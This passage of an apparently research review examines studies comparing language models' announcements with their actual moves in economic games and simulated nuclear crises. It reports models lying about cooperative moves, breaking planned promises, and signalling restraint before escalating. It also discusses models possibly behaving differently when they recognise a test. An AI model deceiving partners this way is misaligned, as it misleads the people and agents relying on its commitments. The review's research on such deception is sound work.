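The stag hunt is more relevant, and its results are worse. In 164 of the 172 trials with a false message, the model claimed to choose the cooperative option and took the safe one. In the standard version of the game, the safe option has the same payoff whatever the other player does, so the lie gains the model nothing and encourages its partner to take a pointless risk. This counts against Taylor and Bergen's suggestion that such lies could still serve the model's self-interest.

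Taylor and Bergen also suggest a possible tradeoff between reasoning ability and honesty, but their evidence is thin. They correlated scores on a mathematics test with how much more each model lied in Matching Pennies than in each of three other conditions. Only the comparison with the stag hunt was significant, with a correlation of 0.81 across seven models. Without Claude Opus, the correlation would be 0.62, which isn't significant with six models.

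### Promises that the experimenters assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine newer models in six one-round games. Two were a public goods game and a volunteer's dilemma. In the other four, players split a restaurant bill, fished in a lake whose fish stock collapsed if they caught too much, chose whether to go to a bar that was pleasant only if fewer than half of them went, or worked on a project whose reward depended on the lowest effort any player made.

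The experimenters listed the possible combinations of announcements for groups of three to five players. For each one, they told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual move. Each model answered five times, and its most common answer counted as its move. The other players existed only in the prompt, so the models could not actually mislead anyone.

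Breaking an assigned announcement is weaker evidence of dishonesty than breaking one's own, because a player that chooses its own announcement can pick a move it is willing to make. Some of the assigned promises were ones no sensible player would keep. In one scenario, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model is assigned an announcement that it will catch two, and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, they catch ten, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake, but the study counts this as a broken promise.

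Shi and colleagues argue that models that deviate from assigned announcements would likely deviate from their own too. This doesn't follow, because a model could break an assigned promise and still keep one it made itself.

The overall deviation rate of 56.6 percent also needs a baseline. The scenarios assign each possible announcement equally often, so a model that completely ignores its announcement will still match it by accident some of the time. If a game has k possible moves,

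deviation rate of a model that ignores its announcement = 1 − 1/k

A model that chose its moves at random would deviate from its announcements 50 percent of the time in the three games with two moves and 83.3 percent of the time in the three games with six, for an average of 66.7 percent. GPT-5-mini deviated in 66.7 percent of scenarios, the same as this baseline. The average for all nine models is 10 percentage points lower, so the announcements had some influence, but not much.

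Shi and colleagues go beyond the overall rate by sorting deviations according to who gains, assuming that everyone else keeps their word. The last column gives the share of opportunities for each kind of deviation that models took:

| Kind of deviation | The model | The group | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Doesn't lose | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Gains | 27.7% |
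| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | Doesn't gain | 19.3% |

The models were much more willing to break a promise for their own benefit when the group didn't lose by it. Calling these cases "win-win" is generous, because in the volunteer's dilemma the group's outcome depends only on whether anybody volunteers. A model that promises to volunteer and then leaves the job to someone else therefore counts as producing a win for everybody.

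The public goods game is a better test of cooperation because every profitable deviation in it is selfish. The middle column below gives each model's deviation rate across all games. The last column, calculated from the published rates for three players, gives the share of its assigned promises to contribute that it broke:

| Model | All games | Promises to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 100% |
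| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B have the same overall rate, but Claude kept about half of its promises to contribute and Qwen kept none. The prompts also instructed every model to maximize its payout, and a similar sentence made several models defect in Pal and colleagues' study.

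### Reasons that leave out the promise

Shi and colleagues also asked the models to explain their moves briefly. GPT-5.1 rated the explanations for 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale. The scale ranged from explanations that didn't mention the announcement to those that reasoned strategically about it.

In 49.6 percent of cases, the explanation never mentioned the announcement. The share was 83 percent for GPT-5-mini, which is consistent with its deviation rate. This model seems to have treated its announcement as irrelevant and calculated the best move without it, which is neither planned deception nor mistaken self-prediction. Looking for deceptive reasoning wouldn't catch this behavior, because the model apparently didn't reason deceptively.

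The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that a majority of the models break promises without showing awareness of it in their explanations, but the paper's own counts don't support this. Only three of the nine models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 30B, left the announcement out of more than half of their explanations. Including explanations that mention the announcement but not the deviation adds only DeepSeek, for a total of four. Qwen3 235B left out the announcement in 19 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26 percent. In one explanation, Claude justified breaking its promise by pointing out that the rules didn't enforce announcements.

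A model's failure to mention its promise in a short explanation is also weak evidence that the promise played no part in the decision. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some companies show users only a filtered version of a model's reasoning. At least one published example looks wrong. Qwen3 30B argues for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but the recorded move is to catch five. Either the model contradicted itself or the researchers paired the explanation with the wrong move.

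### When models make their own promises

*When Agents Lie*, the later study by Shi and colleagues, fixes the main weakness of the earlier one by letting models write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, the players planned privately, took turns announcing their moves, and chose their actual moves after seeing all the announcements. After every round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

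The table below shows how often models broke their announcements in groups made up of copies of one model. The figures in parentheses, calculated from the published breakdown, show how many of those broken announcements already differed from the private plan. Each cell covers 1,000 moves:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
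| Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Joint project | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Each of the three models was more honest in some games than in others. Llama kept its promises about 90 percent of the time in the lake game and almost never in the bar game. Claude kept every promise in the joint project but broke most of its promises in the volunteer's dilemma. A single figure for how often a model breaks promises would therefore depend mostly on which games the researchers chose.

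Shi and colleagues describe the broken promises as overwhelmingly planned, except for GPT-5.2's in the volunteer's dilemma. That description fits Llama, where 93 percent of broken promises across the six games were already in the private plan, but it fits Claude (74 percent) and GPT-5.2 (65 percent) less well. Many of the unplanned breaks came in games where a sensible player might change its mind after hearing the others. For example, if somebody else has just promised to volunteer, a player can back out to avoid the loss from volunteering.

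Players can all lose if everyone breaks a promise to cooperate. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, 98 percent of the Llama players announced that they would volunteer. None of them did, and every player lost 5 points. If they had all kept their promises, nobody would have lost anything.

The plans are also weaker evidence of private intent than they appear. Shi and colleagues asked the model separately what it would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. They also reminded the model of its plan before the final move. They acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

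### Breaking one's word while cooperating

The restaurant game, known as the diner's dilemma, shows why a broken promise isn't the same as a failure to cooperate. Five diners agree to split the bill evenly. The expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, while the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner's score is the value of their dish minus a fifth of the bill:

| Others who order the expensive dish | You order cheap | You order expensive |
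|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 2.0 |

Ordering the expensive dish gains you 3.8 points whatever the others order, because you enjoy it 5 points more and your share of the bill rises by 1.2. But each of the other four shares also rises by 1.2, so the others lose 4.8 points in total. Everybody gets 3 points if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. The game is therefore a social dilemma, and ordering the cheap dish is the cooperative move.

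In this game, GPT-5.2 players ordered a different dish from the one they had announced in 97 percent of rounds, and Llama players did so in 98 percent. The GPT players did this in the way we would expect, announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, and averaged exactly 2.00 points. The Llama players announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so their groups cooperated almost perfectly and averaged 2.99 points.

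It's unclear why Llama did this, because a player gains nothing obvious by announcing a selfish move and then making a generous one. It didn't make the players trust each other either. The Llama players rated each other 1.07 on average, on a scale where 1 means a player "will definitely defect/lie", although practically all of them had cooperated in every round.

Claude changed in the opposite way. All the Claude players broke their word in the first round, but in later rounds they did so only 6 to 28 percent of the time. They became more honest about ordering the expensive dish but kept ordering it, so their average score stayed at about 2.00. Their trust in each other rose from 1.00 to 2.92, so the trust ratings seem to track honesty rather than cooperation.

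In the public goods game, too, both models became much more honest, but only Claude became more cooperative. Each player had 5 tokens, and the average score equals 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate contributions from the scores. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last, but its average contribution in the last round was only 0.06 tokens. Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 100 to 8 percent, while its average contribution rose from nothing to about 2.1 tokens.

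Llama's cooperation in the diner's dilemma also depended on which models it played with. A single Llama player among four GPT-5.2 players averaged 0.82 points, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude players, it averaged 0.02 points, compared with 2.62 for the others. If the other players always ordered the expensive dish, these scores imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT and 52 percent with Claude.

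Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to a misunderstanding, in which Llama treats announcements as commitments and the others treat them as empty talk. This may partly explain the losses in groups with GPT, which broke its word in 79 percent of rounds. It doesn't explain the groups with Claude well, because Claude broke its word in only 14 percent of rounds and Llama still lost more. Claude mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it, and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time anyway. Llama's losses in those groups therefore came mainly from its partners' selfishness rather than their dishonesty.

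A study of cooperation therefore has to record what each player promised as well as whether the player kept the promise. Counting only broken promises will make the Llama groups look worse than the Claude groups, even though the Llama players earned about 50 percent more.

### Signals and actions in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared models' public statements with their private actions in 21 simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, with 1000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

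Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signaled 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini did so 50 percent of the time. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signaled, and at high levels 60 percent were. In one game against GPT-5.2, it signaled nuclear posturing (175) and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike (850). Gemini tended to exceed its signals at every level.

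Payne interprets Claude's record as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. Some of what Claude wrote fits this, such as its explanation that it was escalating because its position had become catastrophic. But sorting turns by action produces part of the pattern automatically. Even if a model's signals and actions differed only at random, its more aggressive actions would tend to exceed the signals from the same turns, because the sorting selects turns with high actions. Sorting by signal would avoid this problem.

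GPT-5.2's behavior depended more on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it usually signaled restraint and showed it. Payne's main example of its deception under a deadline is a game against Gemini:

| Turn | Signal | Action chosen | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000 |

On turn 19, its most destructive turn, GPT-5.2 signaled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that. The action became full nuclear war only because the simulation occasionally replaces a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. A turn earlier, GPT-5.2 had done less than it threatened. Gemini had learned to discount such threats and predicted that GPT-5.2 would not use nuclear weapons.

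As in the diner's dilemma, the match rate measures reliability rather than cooperation. A model can miss a match by acting more peacefully than it signalled, or achieve one by carrying out a nuclear threat. Cooperation has to be measured from the actions themselves, and by that measure the models did badly. None of them ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

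The timing of the signals also makes them unlike ordinary promises. Both sides completed each turn independently, so a signal apparently couldn't affect the rival's action on the same turn, only the sender's reputation on later turns. A model may therefore have sent false signals partly to manage its reputation and partly because it gave the signals little weight.

Researchers have also criticized wargames with language models on other grounds. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were considerably more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. Payne objects that earlier studies mostly used single decisions or simplified payoffs, in which reputations can't develop.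 This is a good reason to prefer longer games, but it doesn't address the models' sensitivity to framing.

If anything, Payne's results support that criticism. GPT-5.2 lost all of its games without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Each pair of rival models also played each scenario at most once, so the results can't show how much of a model's record in a given scenario was due to chance.

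Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning, and this tournament had no human players. The models were also playing characters, one of whom was a risk-tolerant leader. Gemini wrote that it knew when it was "performing for the cameras". Some of the false signals may therefore be part of a model's portrayal of such a leader, and the same model might be more reliable when it makes a promise without playing a character.

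## Whether game payoffs matter to a language model

Comparing what a model says with how it plays assumes that the model has something to lose by its moves but not by its words. If a person claims to be generous and then keeps all the money, the obvious explanation is that sharing would have cost them money, unlike the claim. This explanation may not work for a model, because all it gets by keeping 100 points is a larger number in its prompt.

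### What payment changes in people

Even in people, the effect of real stakes depends a lot on the choice. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 20 people each received £20 and were told somebody in another room was about to get 20 electric shocks. They could pay up to £1 to weaken each shock, and the full £1 stopped it. They then watched the other person's hand on video. At the end, they could multiply whatever money they had left by a random number of up to ten. The videos were recordings, but participants thought they were live, and the researchers excluded four who seriously doubted it. Another 26 people only read about the situation and imagined what they would do.

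The people with real money kept an average of £12.52, and the people who imagined it kept an average of £1.53. In a survey of 88 other people, 74 percent expected the opposite, that participants would be less willing to harm somebody when the task was real.

But the two tasks differed in more than the money. In the imagined version, people chose whether to spend the £20 on stopping all the shocks or keep it. The published average and standard deviation are what we would get if two of the 26 people kept everything and the rest kept nothing. In the real task, people could compromise by paying 40p for a weaker shock. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues added more detail to the hypothetical problem, and people's answers moved closer to real behavior. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the lack of detail in the hypothetical question.

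Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, isolated the effect of payment better. They had 756 people play one of four games online, either for points worth up to $1 or for points worth nothing. In the dictator game, people gave away 43.8 percent of their points when the points were worth nothing and 33.2 percent when they were worth money. Payment had no significant effect on contributions in the public goods game or on either player in the trust game. With only about 95 people per condition, the study could have missed small effects, but payment had the clearest effect in the dictator game, where giving brought no return.

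Raising the stakes further often changes little. In *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes*, Raihani, Mace and Lamba (2013) found that stake size hardly affected American players in a dictator game, while Indian players were less generous with $10. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* reviews an Indonesian study in which multiplying the stakes by 40 left ultimatum game offers unchanged. Offers fell in an Indian study where the largest stake was about a year's income, but the researchers had also told players that the lowest possible offer was the rational one.

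The effect seems stronger when the same person faces several stake sizes. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016) had each participant play prisoner's dilemmas with different stakes. People cooperated more in whichever games had the lower stakes, regardless of the absolute amounts.

Unpaid choices are therefore still some evidence about people, but they can overstate how much people give. This mainly affects the level gap. Thielmann and colleagues found that personality predicted behavior about equally well with and without payment, so rank agreement may hold even if everyone gives less when the money is real.

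### What a model could gain or lose

In most studies of language models, as in Amir and colleagues' unpaid games, the points buy nothing. The researchers also don't train the model on its score. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments and found that four described a hypothetical payment to the model, six didn't, and two did so for some tasks. Models have sometimes objected to the idea of payment, and in one of the experiments a model replied that it could not "accept tokens as payment".

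Models nevertheless treat points consistently as something to pursue. Wang and colleagues had four models divide 100 points in each of 25 rounds, either between two risky accounts or between themselves and another player. The exchange rate between points and payoffs changed every round. The researchers scored the choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all of a player's choices could have maximized the same preferences. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994, higher than the people in a comparable experiment.

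Assigning a persona such as an occupation changed what the models preferred in games but not how consistent their choices were. Models may therefore be good at pursuing whatever preferences a prompt suggests. This doesn't show that they gain anything from the payoffs, since a novelist can also make consistent choices for a character without receiving what the character wins.

A person who receives £12 for playing a game can spend it, and may have been paid by the same laboratory before. In a one-off experiment, a model has only the prompt, which is the same whether or not the experimenter makes the promised payment. The model's move can therefore depend on what the prompt says about the payment, but not on whether the payment happens. To find out whether models treat real stakes differently, researchers have to vary the description of the payment and keep the rest of the game the same.

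Some prompts describe real stakes for someone else. In the dictator game from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), the prompt says that every token the model gives away will become a cash bonus for a participant from Prolific, an online research platform. This gives the model a possible reason to care about the recipient, but no use for the tokens it keeps. The prompt also calls the recipient "another" Prolific participant, which implies that the model is one too.

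### Paying a model in tokens

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) tried to give models something of their own to lose. In December 2022, they offered four OpenAI models tokens, the small pieces of text by which OpenAI bills its customers. They promised in the prompt to buy a certain number of tokens from OpenAI "to use your services".

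They first checked whether the models would take the tokens when nobody else was involved. In one prompt, the model wrote how many tokens to accept, from 0 to the full amount. In the other, it wrote how many to refuse, so writing "0" got it the full amount. Using both prompts guards against a model that just repeats the largest or smallest number it sees. They tested every whole-number amount from 10 to 1,000.

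The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the maximum in 92 percent of its decisions, while the other three did so in 16 to 19 percent of their intelligible ones. Johnson and Obradovich therefore focus on text-davinci-003, because we can learn little from a model giving tokens away if it doesn't take them when they are free.

In the dictator game, text-davinci-003 shared a median of about 30 percent. It shared more with the other OpenAI models (32 to 36 percent) than with an unnamed charity (24 percent) or the experimenter (22 percent).

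The comparison with the refusal prompt is more informative than the 30 percent. In both that prompt and the dictator game, the model could get all the tokens by writing "0". Text-davinci-003 wrote "0" in 98 percent of its decisions when the alternative was to refuse tokens, but usually gave some up when the alternative was to share them. Its sharing was therefore not just a failure to find the answer that earned the most tokens. The model could still have been responding to the word "share", which tends to come before generous behavior in training text.

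The payment was meant to give each choice a consequence outside the conversation, and for the charity and the experimenter that consequence was money. It's much less clear that the model received anything. The money for the tokens goes to OpenAI, and the experimenter decides how to use the tokens. To count them as a reward for the model, we would have to assume that being used more is good for it, which the experiment doesn't test. The largest prize, 1,000 tokens, is only enough for roughly 750 words. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers carried out the promised purchases.

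The bigger problem is that Johnson and Obradovich didn't include a version with imaginary tokens, so we can't tell whether text-davinci-003 would have shared a different amount if the prompt had said that no purchase would take place. Amir and colleagues could show that money made people less generous because they also had people play without it.

### Multiplying all the payoffs

Researchers can also test whether the size of the payoffs matters. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had pairs of models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the points were penalties, so lower was better:

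| | Other player picks B | Other player picks A |
|---|---|---|
| You pick B (cooperate) | 2 for you | 10 for you |
| You pick A (defect) | 0 for you | 6 for you |

The researchers multiplied every penalty by the same number, m, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In a single round, defecting reduces a player's penalty by 2m points if the other player cooperates and by 4m if they defect, so it is the better option for every m. Over ten rounds, each strategy's total penalty is also multiplied by m, so the ranking of strategies stays the same. A player that cares only about its penalties should therefore play the same way at every scale.

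None of the five models did. These are the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok and GPT cooperated more as the penalties grew, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude's cooperation dipped and then recovered. For each model, the effect was about twice as large in the prompt language where it was largest as in the one where it was smallest, among the five tested. Wording may explain part of the difference between languages, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximize a reward.

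An earlier version of the study, with three different models, reported that larger stakes made models more cooperative and argued that this was a sign of alignment training. The newer version is more convincing. It finds that larger stakes do not shift all models in the same direction, and it does not commit to a cause.

The results show that the numbers affect models' moves, but not that the models have anything at stake. The earlier version describes the penalties as years in prison, so 2 years becomes about a week at the smallest scale and 2,000 years at the largest. A player that also cared about something with a fixed value, such as loyalty to its partner, might sensibly cooperate at one scale and not the other. But we would expect large penalties to matter to such a player at least as much as small ones. Instead, most of the change happened at multipliers of 1 or less, with no consistent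 pattern between 1 and 1,000. Huynh and colleagues suggest that one reason may be how models process numbers below 1, which are rarer in text.

The strangest results come from the personas. The prompts told each model to be either cooperative or selfish. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models cooperated with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one:

| Model | Multiplier of 0.1 or less | Multiplier of 0.25 or more |
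|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Qwen cooperated far more when it was supposed to be selfish. One simple explanation is that it sometimes read the penalties as rewards. If higher numbers are better, a selfish player picks B, which gets it 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0. But both players do better if they both pick A, which gets them 6 each instead of 2. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the cooperative option is now A instead of B. A selfish player that misread the table would therefore pick B and look almost perfectly cooperative in the results.

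The contradictory Arabic and Chinese prompts can't be the whole explanation, because even a complete reversal of the personas in two of the five languages would produce an average difference of only 40 points. Misreading also doesn't explain by itself why the effect was stronger with small payoffs. Researchers could easily check for misreading by asking the models which outcome is best for them. Until somebody does, the cooperation rates for Qwen and Grok are hard to interpret.

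Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, repeated one of Yamagishi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, all now old models. They added a payoff table to their prompts because, in early trials, models failed to work out the payoffs from a description. None of the three models showed the human pattern of cooperating less at higher stakes. They cooperated most at whichever stake came first in the prompt, so the order of the stakes affected cooperation more than their size.

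### Prompts that assign a goal

An assigned goal may be the closest thing a model has to a stake in these games. Alignment training rewards models for doing what the prompt asks, so a model told to maximize its points has a reason to pursue them, even if they can't be exchanged for anything. Similarly, economists pay participants to make sure they want the points.

A model that defects after the prompt tells it to maximize its points may just be following instructions, so its defection is no longer a sign of selfishness. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which models turned down unfair offers, much as people do, unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximizers. A similar instruction made several models defect in Pal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas.

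Instructing a model to maximize its points can create a gap between what it says it will do and what it does. In an invented example, a model predicts that it will cooperate 80 percent of the time. It cooperates 75 percent of the time when the prompt gives only the rules, but 5 percent when the prompt also includes that instruction. The level gap is 5 percentage points in the first case and 75 in the second. If the model made its prediction without seeing the instruction, the larger gap mostly measures the instruction's effect.

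Models don't always follow an instruction to earn money. In Phelps and Russell's dictator game, models told to play altruistic characters gave money away. But their role conflicted with the instruction to earn money, and giving was one way of playing the role.

Removing the goal doesn't make the test neutral either, because a model that sees only a table of points has to infer what they are for. It might treat the game as a textbook exercise or as a chance to set a good example. It is probably best to run the game both with and without the goal, and to use the same wording when asking the model for its prediction. The version without a goal is better for measuring what a model does by default, while the version with one is better for predicting what it will do for a user who wants to win.

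### Tests, customers and clients

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a game as a test. It might cooperate more if it interprets the game as a test of its character, or defect more if it interprets the game as a test of its grasp of game theory.

Hiding the game's name doesn't solve this, since a model can recognize a prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs. Changing the setting, as Cook and colleagues did with their currency exchange, seems to do more, but it also removes the social reasons for sharing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of test recognition. A cleaner experiment would keep the game the same, vary whether the prompt describes the outcome as real, and ask the model afterward whether it believed the description. Asking beforehand could suggest that the game is a test.

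When a model acts as an agent, such as by negotiating a contract or running a shop, it spends its client's money, so the client pays for a generous offer and the model loses nothing. If the client asked for the best price and the model gave half the gains to the other side, most people would say it had failed at its job. A model that defects on its client's behalf may be acting loyally. Questionnaires about altruism don't usually specify whose money the model would be giving away.

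Blandfort and Pawar's simulated airline has this structure, because a model that breaks the rules for a customer helps the customer but harms the airline. Rule-breaking there could count as either kindness or disloyalty, so the weak match between models' predictions and their behavior is little evidence of whether models that claim to be cooperative are good business partners.

Whether a model cares about the payoffs may not matter for predicting what such agents will do. A bad trade loses the same amount of money whether or not the model cares. Researchers do need to know whether the model makes the same move in a test as it would with real money. They can test this more closely with models than with people, since no experiment can make an imaginary £20 feel exactly like a real one to a person. If a model acts only on the text it receives, a researcher can record everything an agent saw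 in a real negotiation, give the same text to a fresh copy of the model, and stop once it decides. The copy has the same information as the original agent, including any clues about whether the situation is real.

A bare table of points is very different from such a recording. To learn which details change the model's move, researchers could start with the table and add details of the real situation one at a time, such as the client's instructions and the history with the other side. They could also vary whether the other side is a person or another AI, as *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) does in the ultimatum game. If the model's moves stay the same from the bare table to the full recording, the points game is a good enough test of that behavior, even if the points mean nothing to the model.

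## Arguments for counting moves and for counting statements

Suppose a model calls itself cooperative and then defects, in a game realistic enough that nobody can attribute the defection to the points being pretend. Someone who wants to know whether the model has a cooperative disposition could conclude from the defection that it doesn't and discount the claim, or they could believe the claim and look for another explanation of the defection. There are serious arguments for both views, and economists have debated the first since the 1930s.

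### The case for moves

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from the theory of consumer demand, because most economists thought nobody could measure it. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he wanted to derive the theory's predictions from restrictions on observable choices alone. He derived only some of them, but in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest by adding further restrictions. Older models use preferences to explain choices, but according to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats a preference ordering as just a formal way of representing them.

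The main restriction is consistency. A player that picks x when it could have had y shouldn't pick y on another occasion when it could have had x. In this invented example, a model divides 100 tokens between itself and a partner in two games:

| | Value of a token kept | Value of a token given | Tokens kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 1 point | 2 points | 80 | 80 for itself, 40 for the partner |
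| Game B | 2 points | 1 point | 20 | 40 for itself, 80 for the partner |

In game A, the model could have produced game B's result by keeping 40 tokens and giving away 40, with 20 left over. In game B, it could have produced game A's result the same way. It therefore chose 80–40 over 40–80 in one game and made the opposite choice in the other, and no fixed ranking of the outcomes fits both choices. Real models can do much better. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 passed a similar test almost perfectly.

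If a model's choices are consistent, a researcher can fit a utility function to them and use it to predict choices in new games, without asking the model anything. Beck distinguishes this method from two stronger claims: that economists should accept only choices as evidence, and that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices. The second claim would settle the dispute about models, because if a cooperative disposition is only a pattern of moves, a statement that conflicts with the pattern must be false. But a researcher can use the method without believing either claim.

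A more familiar argument for moves is that costly acts are harder to fake than words. We can put this in terms of odds. An observation changes the odds that a model is cooperative rather than selfish by the ratio

how often cooperative models do this / how often selfish models do this

Suppose that 95 percent of cooperative models claim to be cooperative, but so do 90 percent of selfish ones. Starting from even odds, the claim raises the probability that the model is cooperative from 50 to 51 percent. If 60 percent of cooperative models but only 5 percent of selfish ones cooperate in the last round of a game, cooperation in that round raises the probability to 92 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

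Among people, the second ratio is high because a selfish person loses money by cooperating but loses nothing by claiming to be nice. This reasoning is weaker for a model, which may lose nothing either way, for example when it recognizes that the game is a test. Still, the argument only requires that cooperative and selfish models differ more in their moves than in their claims. Models' moves do differ a lot, while most of their questionnaire scores are close together. The moves therefore vary enough to reflect differences in cooperative disposition, though this doesn't prove that they do.

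Finally, most people who ask about a model's disposition want to know what it will do. A company whose purchasing agent negotiates with another firm's agent needs to know whether the other agent will keep a deal. That agent's description of its own character matters only if it helps predict this.

This is a good reason to care about a model's future moves, but a weaker reason to rely on its past ones, because the researcher still has to infer from the games a model has played how it will act in the situations it will face. Abels and colleagues did roughly what revealed preference theory recommends, and the preferences they inferred did not consistently predict moves in social dilemmas.

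### What a move leaves out

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, is the best-known critic of revealed preference theory. In *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), he points out that under the theory, anyone who chooses consistently counts as maximizing their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a political militant. A researcher who fits utility functions to these people's choices can tell them apart if they choose differently, but can't tell apart two motives that lead to the same choice.

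The prisoner's dilemma is an example Sen had already used against the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Suppose that both players care only about their own points, but each follows a rule of acting as if it preferred mutual cooperation to exploiting the other. If each also expects the other to follow the rule, both cooperate and get 3 points each instead of 1. Peacock notes in *Conclusion* that Sen stressed that such players do better by their "true" preferences. An observer who inferred their preferences from their moves would wrongly conclude that they prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other.

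In *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, Hédoin describes how modern defenders of the theory reply to Sen. They accept that people have motives and other hidden psychological processes, but say the theory doesn't need to describe them, so Sen's criticism does no harm. This reply works as long as the situation stays the same. But two motives that produce the same move in one game can produce different moves in the next, so anyone who wants to predict behavior in a new game has a practical reason to find out which motive produced the earlier move.

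Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thinks the problem is especially easy to see in games. A player in a prisoner's dilemma chooses only its own move, but the payoffs depend on which of four outcomes both players' moves produce. The player can't choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so its move can't directly reveal which it prefers. The move also depends partly on what the player expects the other to do.

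More generally, choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it's avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about her next meal.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that this objection requires only a small concession. The theorist has to describe the options as the chooser sees them, so Sam counts as having chosen avocado. But the theorist can still treat a preference as a pattern in choices between those options.

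This may well be enough to save economics, but it gives up most of the appeal of using moves as evidence about models. The researcher now has to know how the model interprets its options, and often the easiest way to find out is to ask it. The change also risks making the theory empty. For example, some of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models cooperated much less when the moves had neutral names instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect". A defender of the theory could say that the models treated these as different options. But if every change of wording creates a new option, any behavior counts as consistent, and choices under one wording no longer predict choices under another.

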